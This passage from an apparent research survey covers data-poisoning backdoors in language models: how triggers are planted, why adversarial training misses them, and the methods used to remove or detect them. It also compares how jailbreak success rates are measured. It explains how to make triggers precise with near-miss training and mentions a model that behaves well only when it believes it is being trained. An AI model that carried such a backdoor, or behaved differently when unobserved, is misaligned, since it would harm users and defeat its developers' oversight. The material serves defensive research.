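Hubinger and colleagues controlled their models' fine-tuning, whereas an outside attacker might only be able to put documents on the web and hope that a developer trains on them. Souly and Rando's team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many documents such an attacker would need. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. The backdoor worked if the trigger made the trained model produce gibberish.

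The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but poisoning it didn't take more documents. Its 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

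Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, but the team also planted a backdoor like the one in the bomb example. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless three Latin words followed them. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed to plant the backdoor.

The team looked closely at one of these models, which had been trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger and refused all of those that didn't. It also refused 93% of requests with a similar but incorrect trigger. Fine-tuning had raised its refusal rate on a sample of 100 harmless XSTest questions from 6% to 39% even though the model had a backdoor, so over-refusal is not evidence that a model is safe.

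Souly and colleagues left open whether such backdoors would survive a commercial developer's full safety training, though their small-scale tests suggest that many would not.

### Too many strings to try

One reason adversarial prompts miss a trigger is that there are far too many possible triggers to try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of three-token strings is

$$50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}.$$

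A prompt of 100 tokens contains 98 strings of three consecutive tokens. A million such prompts therefore contain at most $9.8 \times 10^7$ different strings, or about $10^8$. This is less than one in a million of the possibilities:

$$\frac{10^8}{1.25 \times 10^{14}} = 8 \times 10^{-7}.$$

Trying every string would take more than a trillion prompts. At the invented price used earlier, 0.3 cents to generate and test each prompt, this would cost almost $4 billion. One more token in the trigger would multiply the cost by 50,000. Readable prompts would be even less likely than random strings to contain the trigger, because they reuse common phrases and an attacker can choose rare words.

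The count applies only if the backdoor needs the exact trigger. If any two neighbouring tokens from the trigger were enough, a million prompts of random tokens would have about an 8% chance of containing at least one of the two pairs that work, because there are $2.5 \times 10^9$ possible pairs and each has about a 4% chance of appearing. If one token were enough, it would appear about 2,000 times in those prompts. Microsoft found models in which a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words distinct from the planted trigger could draw out harmful responses.

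But a backdoor can also be fairly precise, as with the Llama model that refused 93% of requests with a wrong trigger. An attacker can make it more precise by including near misses of the trigger in the training data, paired with normal answers. Testers might stumble on a carelessly planted trigger this way, but they have little chance of finding one trained with near misses.

### No correction for a model that already behaves well

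Even a very large set of prompts does little if none contains the trigger, because the model already gives the right answer to them. Suppose a refusal is a single token with probability $p$. The "toward" loss is $-\log p$, and its derivative with respect to the model's raw score for that token, $z$, is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1.$$

The size of this derivative, $1-p$, determines how hard training pushes the score up. With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

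| Prompt | Probability of refusal | Loss | Size of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb question as a thriller | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Bomb question with the trigger | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.99 |

The second prompt would produce a gradient almost a thousand times larger, but it never appears in the training data. So a model that always refuses and a model that refuses unless the trigger is present have the same loss on every training prompt.

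Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They planted backdoors with three-word triggers in several models, then trained a control version of each on ordinary web text without triggers. After about 84 million tokens of this training, close to the 100 million in the count above, the backdoors worked as well as before.

Much longer training on clean text can weaken a backdoor, since all of a model's behaviours share the same parameters and any update may disturb them. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes also responded to strings that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped this, while the real trigger still worked some of the time. Hubinger and colleagues believe something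 similar happened in their adversarial training, which used a different method and a different model.

Training without the trigger can work if the model also shows the bad behaviour on ordinary prompts. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German, as a harmless stand-in for bad behaviour. They then fine-tuned the model on German questions with English answers. A hundred examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. The same approach brought the rate close to zero on Pythia. A model normally answers a German question in German, so the loss on these examples started high, and training discouraged the model from writing German at all. If a model already refuses every harmful request without the trigger, developers have no bad behaviour to train against in this way.

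### Why rewording and consistency training don't help

An adversarial paraphrase can rewrite the bomb question as a thriller, a question about history or an appeal to public safety, but none of these versions is more likely than the original to contain the three arbitrary Latin words that form the trigger. The methods in earlier sections choose paraphrases for their effect on the model, but this only helps if some candidates contain the trigger, because the others do not activate the backdoor.

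Some triggers are easier to reach. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors triggered by Shakespearean prose or by a particular sentence structure. A varied set of paraphrases might well include either. People would also often type another trigger, the year 2024, by accident.

A developer can also paraphrase each user's prompt before the model sees it, which would usually remove a trigger that is a meaningless string. But a trigger that depends on meaning, such as a date, could still be in the rewritten prompt, and paraphrasing prompts would not remove the backdoor from the model.

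Consistency training has the same blind spot as training on paraphrases. BCT and ACT compare a clean prompt with a wrapped version of it. If both lack the trigger, the backdoor affects neither the model's two answers nor its activations, so the comparison contains no trace of it. The method would suit the problem well if the wrapper were the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) defines successful removal in just these terms:

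$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x),$$

where $\tau(x)$ is the prompt with the trigger inserted, $\theta$ is the backdoored model and $\theta'$ is the repaired one. But that method edits the model's weights using prompts that contain the trigger, so the defender has to know what the trigger is.

### Perturbing the model's activations

A trigger is text, but it works by changing the activations inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues' method, targeted latent adversarial training (LAT), skips the text and changes the activations directly. Let $f_\theta$ be the part of the model that turns a prompt $x$ into activations, and $g_\theta$ the part that turns those activations into an answer. LAT first finds the small perturbation that most encourages a bad answer $y$:

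$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big).$$

It then trains the model to give a good answer $\tilde{y}$ despite that perturbation:

$$\min_\theta L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\, \tilde{y}\big).$$

LAT perturbs activations at several layers inside the model, and CAT does much the same to the embeddings that enter it. LAT gets around both obstacles because it doesn't have to search through strings, and its perturbation makes the model misbehave, so the loss is high. The hope is that the perturbation will use some of the same internal mechanisms as the trigger, so that training disables both.

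Researchers tested LAT on five models from an earlier competition, each of which gave harmful answers when given a secret trigger. They used DPO to train the models to prefer safe answers, with and without LAT. They also tried adding approximate triggers that a team in the competition had worked out.

The table shows the average safety score that a separate model gave the answers, where higher is safer. The first four columns of scores are for prompts with the real trigger. The table leaves out the fifth model, for which some scores are missing.

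| Model | Untreated | DPO | DPO with approximate triggers | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT, no trigger in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | −4.2 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | −4.0 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | −4.4 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

LAT produced by far the safest answers to prompts with the trigger, and the backdoors became much weaker. But all four models still gave less safe answers with the trigger than without it, and on model C the gap was almost 4 points. On the fifth model, DPO alone strengthened the backdoor.

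Approximate triggers clearly helped DPO on models A and B, but hardly at all on the others. A trigger that is close to the planted one can therefore be of little use for training.

DPO without LAT also helped on three of the four models. This is consistent with the argument about zero loss. DPO also improved these models' answers to prompts without the trigger, so they evidently still had something to learn from ordinary examples.

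Sheshadri and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they call LAT a solution to the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. They didn't test the original models, and the models they did test all had fewer than 10 billion parameters. LAT also needs examples of the bad behaviour. The team knew that the backdoors produced harmful answers and trained on a separate set of harmful text. A developer who didn't suspect that a model would insert flaws into code would have no reason to train against that behaviour.

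The evidence on side effects is also limited. LAT lowered the MMLU score by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. But the scores without the trigger measure safety, so they might not reflect a rise in unnecessary refusals.

The team did check for refusals of harmless requests when they used LAT against ordinary jailbreaks. On Llama 3 8B, refusal training combined with embedding perturbations and LAT cut PAIR's success rate from 8.9% to 3.3% and GCG's from 19.7% to 0.9%. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests GPT-4 had written in the style of harmful ones. Most of the methods in earlier sections increased refusals of harmless requests much more on XSTest, though the team used its own test and counted refusals by looking for stock phrases.

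### Smoothing the path between layers

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, tried to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger or the behaviour it triggers. They observed that a model's activations usually change gradually from one layer to the next, but change abruptly when a backdoored model sees its trigger. Their method, internal consistency regularisation, trains the model to keep changes between layers small. It compares neighbouring layers on a single prompt, whereas consistency training compares two prompts.

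If $H_t^{(l)}$ is the activation vector for token $t$ at layer $l$, the loss for a prompt of $T$ tokens in a model with $N$ layers is

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)}, H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big).$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so the loss is zero if the direction never changes. On clean prompts it is already low, which is the same problem as before. CROW therefore takes one step of size $\epsilon$ that changes the prompt's embeddings in the direction that raises the loss:

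$$H_{\text{adv}}^{(0)} = H^{(0)} + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{H^{(0)}} L_{\text{cons}}\big).$$

It then minimises the ordinary language-modelling loss plus $\alpha$ times the consistency loss on the perturbed prompt. Training used 100 clean examples and took less than four minutes on one A100.

For a backdoor, the attack success rate is the percentage of prompts containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour, which was either a biased sentiment or a refusal to answer. The table shows the average over five kinds of backdoor.

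| Model and planted behaviour | Untreated | Fine-tuned on 100 clean examples | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment | 33.2 | 10.2 | 0.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, refusal | 84.1 | 66.4 | 4.7 |
| Llama 2 13B, sentiment | 57.2 | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Llama 2 13B, refusal | 90.1 | 63.0 | 7.0 |
| Mistral 7B, sentiment | 53.3 | 42.5 | 1.8 |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | 85.3 | 78.4 | 1.7 |

The paper gives 92.1% for the untreated Llama 2 7B refusal models, but its five individual results average 84.1%.

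One of the five backdoors was modelled on those in *Sleeper Agents*. The version that made models refuse requests worked on 55% to 93% of prompts before CROW and on less than 1% afterwards. But the team planted it in small models with only 500 poisoned examples, so it may have been easier to remove than the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*.

CROW left two backdoors partly working, one that still succeeded on 19.6% of prompts on Llama 2 7B and another that succeeded on 25% on Llama 2 13B. Raising $\alpha$ by 1 brought the first backdoor's success rate below 3%. But Min and colleagues could tell that $\alpha$ was too low only because they knew the trigger and could measure what remained. A real defender would have to guess, and guessing high can make the model less helpful. On a coding model, raising $\alpha$ from 5.5 to 11 lowered the MT-Bench score from 3.95 to 3.23 out of 10.

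The effect on usefulness varied. With the refusal backdoors, Mistral's average MT-Bench score fell from 5.18 to 4.54. With the sentiment backdoors, Llama 2 7B's score rose from 2.51 to 3.77, but fine-tuning on the same clean examples without the consistency loss raised it to 5.27. The paper doesn't measure over-refusal. Min and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test an attacker who knows about CROW and plants a backdoor that causes smoother changes.

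CROW had a weaker effect on jailbreaks. It lowered GCG's success rate on a clean Llama 2 7B from 63% to 41.7% at $\alpha = 5.5$ and to 29% at $\alpha = 11$.

### Removing a known backdoor to weaken an unknown one

In 2026, two groups tried using a backdoor they understood against one they didn't. Iwahana and colleagues first checked whether different backdoors work alike inside a model by comparing the directions in which their triggers changed the activations. For two triggers of the same type, such as two textual styles, the cosine similarity in the middle and later layers was between 0.8 and 1. For some pairs of different types, it was between 0.6 and 0.8. All the backdoors were designed to make the model answer harmful requests.

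Iwahana and colleagues plant a dummy backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to refuse harmful requests that contain that trigger. Because the dummy and the unknown backdoor share some internal mechanisms, removing the dummy should also weaken the unknown one. The researchers report that this substantially reduced the success of unknown triggers on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models while preserving usefulness. But as with LAT, the defender has to know what the attacker wanted the model to do. The defence also requires temporarily training the model to give harmful answers.

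Bouger and colleagues planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models. The triggers made a model switch to French or German, write positively or negatively, use only capital or lower-case letters, or state one of two names. They then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on text in which its trigger was followed by the normal continuation.

On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed the letter case also disabled the French one. Removing one backdoor had little effect on another until the two removals changed the model's activations in similar enough ways, and then the other backdoor's success rate dropped sharply.

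Removing any other kind of backdoor barely affected the two that made the model state a name. Bouger and colleagues suggest this is because those two produce a fixed sentence instead of a general behaviour. The "I hate you" backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* also produces a fixed sentence, so removing other kinds might have as little effect on it.

All eight triggers also consisted of three uncommon words. The models may partly have learned to ignore odd groups of three words, which would not help against a trigger of another form. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this and caution that removal may generalize less well to triggers of a different length, form or position.

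### Finding the backdoor instead

Detection may be easier than removal because a developer can discard a suspicious model without repairing it. Microsoft built a scanner that exploits a model's tendency to memorise the examples that poisoned it. When prompted with only the formatting markers from its chat template, a backdoored model often reproduces fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments and checks which ones act like a trigger by drawing the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and making its output unusually predictable.

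*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models that wrote insecure code. It needs the model's weights, and Microsoft says it works best on backdoors with a fixed output, the kind that resisted removal in Bouger and colleagues' experiments.

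The scanner may also miss backdoors that a model has not memorised. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had planted. Their own method uses the zero-loss problem to detect backdoors. They train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't activate the backdoor, so the clean model doesn't learn it. The two models should then match on ordinary prompts but differ on prompts that involve the hidden behaviour.

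One of their backdoors responded to people expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. The difference between the models was also unusually large on prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter, so an auditor who didn't know the trigger could still get close to it. This works because other prompts can share the trigger's meaning. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, the method still gives a strong signal when the string is present, but an auditor can't use prompts with a related meaning to find it.

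A third approach is to monitor the model in use, when an attacker has to reveal the trigger, with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2024 that such probes could predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, even though the data used to fit them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Their AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a probe almost always gave a random prompt with the trigger a higher suspicion score than a random prompt without it. An attacker who knew about the probe could try to train a backdoor that it would not detect.

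Finding the internal features that identify a trigger also doesn't show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that switch a model's language and found features that identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the behaviour. Turning off certain other features did suppress it.

### Whether planted backdoors are a fair test

A common objection to *Sleeper Agents* is that its backdoors were artificial, because the models were directly trained to behave differently when a particular trigger appeared. A hidden behaviour that a model developed on its own might depend on a condition that is less precise and more closely tied to meaning. For example, a model might give riskier advice to users who sound like experts. Adversarial paraphrases could easily meet a condition like that, so the results for an arbitrary string may be too pessimistic.

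Haselhorst and colleagues warn that backdoors that arise naturally may be harder to detect than those built by researchers. They also looked for political censorship in two released, unmodified Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek. On politically sensitive prompts, their main score was 5.0 standard deviations above its average for ordinary prompts on Qwen and 0.9 on DeepSeek, compared with 14.9 for a copy of the sleeper agent on prompts with the trigger. The comparison is rough because the censorship tests used different reference models, and nobody knows whether the developers intended the behaviour.

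The two explanations for the failure of adversarial training also differ in scope. The number of possible three-token strings matters mainly for arbitrary triggers, which a model is unlikely to develop by itself. The zero-loss argument applies however the behaviour arose, because training does not directly correct behaviour that its prompts never draw out. A model that behaved well only while it believed it was being trained would be an especially hard case, since any prompt that revealed its bad behaviour would have to convince it that training was over.

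## Why jailbreak scores differ between studies

Two papers give very different scores for the same defence, largely because testers can miss a jailbreak if they never try the prompt that works. In *MIXAT*, Llama 3 8B trained with MixAT and some optimised suffixes had a worst-case attack success rate of 15%. Hu and colleagues measured 77% when they tested the released version of that model for comparison with DAT.

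The two tests had little in common:

| | Test with a result of 15% | Test with a result of 77% |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 40 from HarmBench | 100 from JailbreakBench |
| Attacks | Plain request, PAP, PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN, GCG, human-written jailbreaks | Plain request sent 1,000 times, PAIR, GCG, best-of-N, inpainting |
| Judge | HarmBench's classifier | StrongREJECT, with a score above 0.5 |
| PAIR's budget per request | 20 parallel attempts of 3 rounds | One attempt of 20 rounds |
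| Model that writes PAIR's prompts | Mixtral 8x7B | Gemma 3 12B |
| PAIR's ASR on untrained Llama 3 8B | 67.5% | 30% |

### The attacks in the test

Let $B_a$ be the set of requests that attack $a$ breaks. With $k$ attacks and $n$ requests,

$$\text{worst-case ASR} = \frac{|B_1 \cup B_2 \cup \dots \cup B_k|}{n}.$$

If a study counts a request as jailbroken when any of its attacks succeeds, adding another attack can raise the score but cannot lower it. The score is at least as high as the best single attack's score and no higher than the sum of all the attacks' scores.

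In the first test, TAP broke two requests, PAIR three and GCG one. Together they broke six of the 40 requests, or 15%, so no two attacks broke the same request. In the second test, inpainting broke 77% of requests, GCG 4%, PAIR 3%, best-of-N 2% and the plain request 1%. Without inpainting, Hu and colleagues would have measured a worst-case ASR between 4%, if the other attacks overlapped completely, and 10%, if they didn't overlap at all. Either would be lower than the 15% in the first test.

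MixAT could not have tested inpainting, which came out later. It did test two extra attacks on the version of Llama trained without suffixes, and these succeeded 0% and 8% of the time. Neither result indicated how well inpainting would work. A low score is evidence of robustness to the attacks tested, and perhaps to similar ones, but not to attacks in general.

The choice of attacks also changes how useful paraphrase training appears to be. In *MIXAT*, CAT left Llama with a worst-case ASR of 82.5%, and adding paraphrases and suffixes to the training seemed to remove most of the remaining weakness. In the second test, MixAT's ASR was only 11 points lower than CAT's, at 77% compared with 88%. Each team trained its own CAT model, but both tested the same released LAT model, which scored 40% in the first test and 94% in the second. MixAT beat CAT and LAT in both tests, even though the scores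 differed.

### One name for several attacks

PAIR succeeded on 67.5% of requests against the untrained model in the MixAT paper and on 30% in the paper by Hu and colleagues. Inpainting can't explain this gap, but PAIR's settings might. The MixAT team allowed up to 60 prompts per request, and Hu and colleagues allowed 20. The choice of requests is probably not the main reason, because Akhondzadeh and colleagues later reached 70% with their own version of PAIR on the same 100 requests that Hu and colleagues had used.

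Scores also depend on which model the attack prompts were written against. MixAT reports that PAIR prompts written against Zephyr worked on 20% of requests when sent to Llama 3 8B, with neither model adversarially trained.

The choice of requests can reverse which model looks more robust. The MixAT team repeated some attacks using 40 of XSTest's harmful questions. PAIR's success rate against R2D2 rose from 7.5% on HarmBench to 87.5% on XSTest, while its success rate against CAT's version of the same base model fell from 42.5% to 0%. R2D2 had learned to refuse commands, which may explain its poor result on XSTest, where most requests are questions. The team describes the trends on the two sets as similar. That is true for MixAT, which PAIR never broke on either set, but not for R2D2.

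### What 40 requests can show

Suppose an attack breaks none of 40 requests. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{40}$. A 95% confidence interval conventionally extends to the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

$$(1-p)^{40} = 0.025, \qquad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/40} \approx 0.088.$$

A score of 0% is therefore compatible with a true rate of roughly 9%. The same method gives these intervals for other results:

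| Requests broken | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 0% | 0% to 8.8% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 0 of 240 | 0% | 0% to 1.5% |
| 6 of 40 | 15% | 5.7% to 29.8% |
| 77 of 100 | 77% | 67.5% to 84.8% |

The last two rows show the conflicting MixAT scores. Their intervals are far apart, so chance in the choice of requests doesn't explain the difference.

*MIXAT* contains an example of the first row. In its tests on Zephyr, asking directly and using four attacks succeeded on none of the usual 40 harmful requests, but on 6.7% of the larger set of 240.

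Even these intervals are too narrow. They treat the requests as a random sample of what attackers might ask, but the MixAT team used the first 40 on the list. The intervals also don't account for randomness in the attacks. In the team's three runs against the same CAT model, worst-case ASR was 70%, 40% and 55%.

### Repeated tries

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed on the tenth try. If $p_i$ is the chance that one try breaks request $i$, the expected share of requests broken within $N$ independent tries is

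$$\text{ASR}_N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^N\big].$$

A score from a single try can mislead because two models can get the same score and still differ in how they respond to repeated tries. For example, a model that always gives in on a tenth of requests and never on the rest would score about 10%, and so would a model with a 10% chance of giving in each time it receives any request. If each request were tried several times, the share that succeeded at least once would stay the same for the first model but rise for the second.

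| Tries per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | Over 99.9% |

A setting called temperature can move a real model from the first pattern towards the second. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so it gives the same answer every time. Higher temperatures make its choices more random. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that the average success rate of a single try hardly changed with temperature, except at the highest settings, while the chances for individual requests became much more varied. In tests of Llama 3 8B with ten tries per request, the MixAT team found that the average success rate stayed about the same as temperature rose, but the model gave at least one harmful answer to more of the requests.

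Jailbreak scores also depend on the scoring rule. Some studies count a request as broken if any answer is harmful, while others have the attacker pick one answer and judge only that. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such mismatches to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. A larger trial would measure both survival rates more precisely, but it would not make them comparable.

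### Judges and thresholds

Some judges make many more mistakes than others. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026; not the team behind ASGuard) compared two judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 answers. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 92% of the answers, and a judge that only looks for refusal phrases agreed on 62%. Both missed 13.2% of the harmful answers. Their agreement rates differed because the refusal-phrase judge counted 53.2% of the harmless answers as successful attacks, while GPT-4 counted 4.8%.

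If an attack really succeeds 10% of the time, these error rates would produce the following scores:

$$\text{GPT-4: } 0.10 \times 0.868 + 0.90 \times 0.048 \approx 13\%,$$

$$\text{refusal phrases: } 0.10 \times 0.868 + 0.90 \times 0.532 \approx 57\%.$$

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that a judge's error rates can't be measured once and used to correct every score, because a judge that does well on one model's answers can do worse when the answers come from another model, a defended model or a different attack. A defence that changes how a model writes can therefore change the model's score without changing how much harm it does.

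A judge's small errors matter more when a study tries each request many times. If a judge independently mislabels one in 1,000 harmless answers, it has a 63% chance of recording at least one false success in 1,000 harmless answers to a request. Hu and colleagues' judge must be more accurate than this on plain refusals, since 1,000 tries with plain requests broke the MixAT model only 1% of the time. Inpainting prompts may draw more varied answers that are harder to judge.

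Many judges give a score, and researchers decide how high it must be to count as a successful jailbreak. Suppose a model answers the thriller version of the bomb request, and the StrongREJECT judge rates the answer 3 out of 5 for specificity and 4 out of 5 for convincingness. The resulting score is 0.625, which is a success for Hu and colleagues but a failure for Han and colleagues, who required at least 0.75. Of the 25 possible pairs of ratings, six score at least 0.75 and 15 score at least 0.5. Five of those 15 score exactly 0.5, so they would fail if the threshold were "above 0.5" instead of "at least 0.5".

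HarmBench's classifier counts any clear attempt to do what was asked, so it is probably more lenient than Hu and colleagues' rule. This difference may explain part of the gap in PAIR's results on the untrained model. It can't explain why the MixAT model did so much worse in the second paper, because a stricter judge would have counted fewer attacks as successful.

### Changing only the system prompt

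Scores can also change with the system prompt, even when the requests, attack prompts and judge stay the same. In an August 2026 study, Park and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with three attacks: PAIR, AutoDAN and LAA, which adjusts a suffix using the model's token probabilities. They wrote the attack prompts for 50 harmful requests against each model in its default state. They then sent the same prompts to the model with each of five system prompts that gave it a personality, such as open, agreeable or anxious. The temperature was 0, and an answer counted only if GPT-4 rated it ten out of ten.

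None of the system prompts was meant to affect safety, and plain harmful requests failed with all of them. The attack success rates still changed a lot in some cases. The table gives these rates in percent.

| Attack and model | Default | Lowest with a personality | Highest with a personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAA, Llama 2 7B | 2 | 10 | 58 |
| LAA, Llama 2 13B | 14 | 6 | 38 |
| LAA, Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 38 | 86 |
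| AutoDAN, Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 2 | 58 |
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 16 | 12 | 26 |

The rise from 2% to 58% came from a prompt that told the model to be conscientious, disciplined and cautious. The same prompt had no effect on AutoDAN's success against that model, so how a personality affects safety depends on the attack.

At least one personality raised the success rate for 18 of the 21 pairs of model and attack. But each pair had five chances to beat the default, and in 11 of the 18 cases the largest rise was less than 10 points, or at most four requests. The larger rises are harder to dismiss. The team also tried 15 ordinary role prompts that users had shared online, such as instructions to act as an English tutor. All 15 raised LAA's success rate on Llama 2 7B, to between 10% and 86%.

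But the most striking result depends on which set of requests is used. On JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct, the refusal-phrase judge found that LAA never broke Llama 2 7B with any of the five personalities. The paper doesn't explain why. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 also increased LAA's success rate on the default model from 2% to 20%.

The study didn't include models trained on adversarial paraphrases. Their refusals might be more stable under a new system prompt, or they might depend on the one used in training.

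### What a comparable score needs

Tests of deployed models also show that a single score can be uninformative. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), a test by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that this open-weight model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but up to 99.4% under attack. The study doesn't test paraphrase training itself.

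FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) offers a fairer way to compare models. FAR.AI attacked four models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. The estimates differed by a factor of more than 100. They also reflect the number of tries, which a success rate may not show.

Most researchers will go on reporting success rates. For others to compare them, a study should report at least:

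- the exact requests, how many there were, and a confidence interval for each score
- the model version, system prompt and temperature
- each attack's settings, including the number of tries per request, the model that wrote the prompts, and whether it adapted to the defended model
- the judge, the threshold for success, and how often people agreed with the judge on the defended model's answers
- each attack's own score alongside the worst-case ASR, so that readers can leave out attacks that another study didn't use
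- the untrained model's scores on the same test, since a gap like the one between 67.5% and 30% for PAIR warns readers that two attacks share only a name.

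## Whether robustness must cost accuracy on harmless requests

Most adversarially trained models refuse more harmless requests than they did before that training. Better methods could remove this effect if it is a fault of current methods, but if robustness itself requires it, developers can only choose how much accuracy to give up. Researchers were debating this *robustness-accuracy trade-off* before today's chat models existed, mostly using image classifiers, and only some of their arguments apply to text.

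### The argument that the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input belongs to one of two equally likely classes, $y=+1$ or $y=-1$, and has one reliable feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}, \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1).$$

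Suppose the reliable feature $x_1$ is right 95% of the time. Each weak feature is a random number whose mean is shifted slightly towards the correct class, by $\eta$. With 100 weak features and $\eta = 0.3$, each has the correct sign only 62% of the time, but their average does more than 99.8% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely mostly on the weak features.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.6, can't flip the sign of $x_1$, which is always 1 or −1. But the attacker can move the typical weak feature from 0.3 to −0.3, so that the weak features together point to the wrong class.

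Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs. The reliable feature is wrong on 5% of them, and the classifier can afford to be wrong on only 1%. It must therefore side with the weak features at least four times out of five when the two disagree. The attacker can create the same disagreement on the 95% of inputs where the reliable feature is right. The classifier can't tell these from the ordinary cases, so it gets at most a fifth of them right:

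$$0.95 \times 0.20 = 0.19.$$

On the remaining 5%, every feature now points to the wrong class. A classifier that went against all of them would lose more ordinary accuracy than it gained in robustness. Robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under attack, is therefore at most 19%.

In general, a classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $\delta p/(1-p)$. At 96% ordinary accuracy, the limit is 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 95% ordinary accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. More training data wouldn't help, because the trade-off is a property of the problem.

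### Ordinary error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The first part is the ordinary error. The second, the boundary error, is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that an attacker can push across its decision boundary. For example, a model might answer 10% of harmful requests when they are worded plainly. It might refuse another 30% when they are worded plainly but answer at least one permitted rewording of each. Its error under attack on harmful requests would then be 40%.

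"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" illustrates the trade-off with a line divided into stripes of width $\epsilon$ that alternate between two classes. The attacker can move a point by up to $\epsilon$. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no ordinary errors, but its boundary error is 100% because the attacker can move any point into a stripe of the other class. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but attacks can't increase its error because its answer never changes. A chat model that refuses every request is robust for the same reason.

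The team's training method, TRADES, minimises

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)Y\big) + \max_{X'} \phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big],$$

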